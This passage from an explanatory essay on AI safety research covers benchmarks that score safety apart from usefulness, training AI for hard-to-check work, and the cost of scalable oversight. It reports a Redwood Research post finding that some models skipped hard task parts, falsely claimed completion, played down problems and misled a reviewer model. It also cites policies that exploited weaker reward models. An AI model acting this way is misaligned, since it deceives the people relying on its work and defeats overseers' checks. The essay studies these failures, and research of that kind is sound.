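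Research on AI agents has the same gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 benchmarks measure only safety, and 12 report safety and usefulness separately. A researcher can't use a safety score alone to tell a safer agent from one that has become too incompetent to do harm.

### Getting better at work that is hard to check

In 2026, some safety researchers began to argue that AI urgently needs to get better at open-ended, conceptually confusing work that nobody can effectively check. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers a future in which people hand over most safety research and strategic decisions to AI, and argues that those systems would have to do such work well. It wants developers to improve this ability faster than general capability, which is a version of the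 differential test.

Current training seems to help capability more than safety. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt says AI is especially good at AI research and development, partly because companies are trying hard to make it so and partly because results in that field are "pretty verifiable". A program can measure whether a change lowered a model's loss, but not whether an argument about the safety of a future system is sound.

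Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that models, mostly Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often skipped difficult parts of large or hard-to-check tasks, claimed to have finished and played down problems. In one small research project, Opus 4.5 left out substantial parts of the work without saying so. Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the write-ups sometimes misled the reviewer into overrating the work. The post is based mainly on one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

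According to the post, the main cause is probably how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If an evaluator can't tell finished work from work that looks finished, training rewards both. The post gave a 70% chance that the specific problems it describes would be greatly reduced within a year, since they also annoy paying customers. It predicted that similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree, and that commercial incentives alone probably wouldn't fix the ones that are harder to measure.

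If that is right, an oversight method helps safety most where programs can't check the answers. Developers already have good rewards for mathematics and code, so an evaluator that transfers from easy algebra to hard algebra adds little to either oversight or capability. One that transferred from short arguments experts can judge to long ones they can't would be much more useful for safety research, and also useful for law, management and consulting, so companies would want it too. Even people who favour this work concede that it blends into general capability research.

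### What cheaper oversight changes

The best case for these methods is that the cost of labels is itself a safety problem. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that researchers will often be able to produce a few labels, but each will be so slow and expensive that they can't check a new batch of actions every time they change the model. It says researchers should consider these cases as well as those where nobody can label anything. If the price of a reliable check falls by 90%, a developer can check ten times as many actions for the same money. A company racing its competitors is also more likely to adopt a safety measure that costs 1% of its budget than one that costs 20%.

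However, developers can spend what they save on more capable models. The direct effect may be small. If cheaper labels save 5% of the cost of a frontier model, as the middle estimate in the previous section suggests, and the developer spends it all on compute, training compute rises by about 5%. On a test where each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, that adds less than 0.2 points. The larger effects come from labels that nobody would have paid people to produce, and from smaller companies that can now afford to compete, which may have less money and less inclination to spend on safety.

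Both arguments assume the cheap checks are good. On work that is hard to check, a policy may exploit a cheap evaluator, as NVIDIA's larger policies did with weaker reward models. The developer could then mistake the higher scores for progress on both safety and capability.
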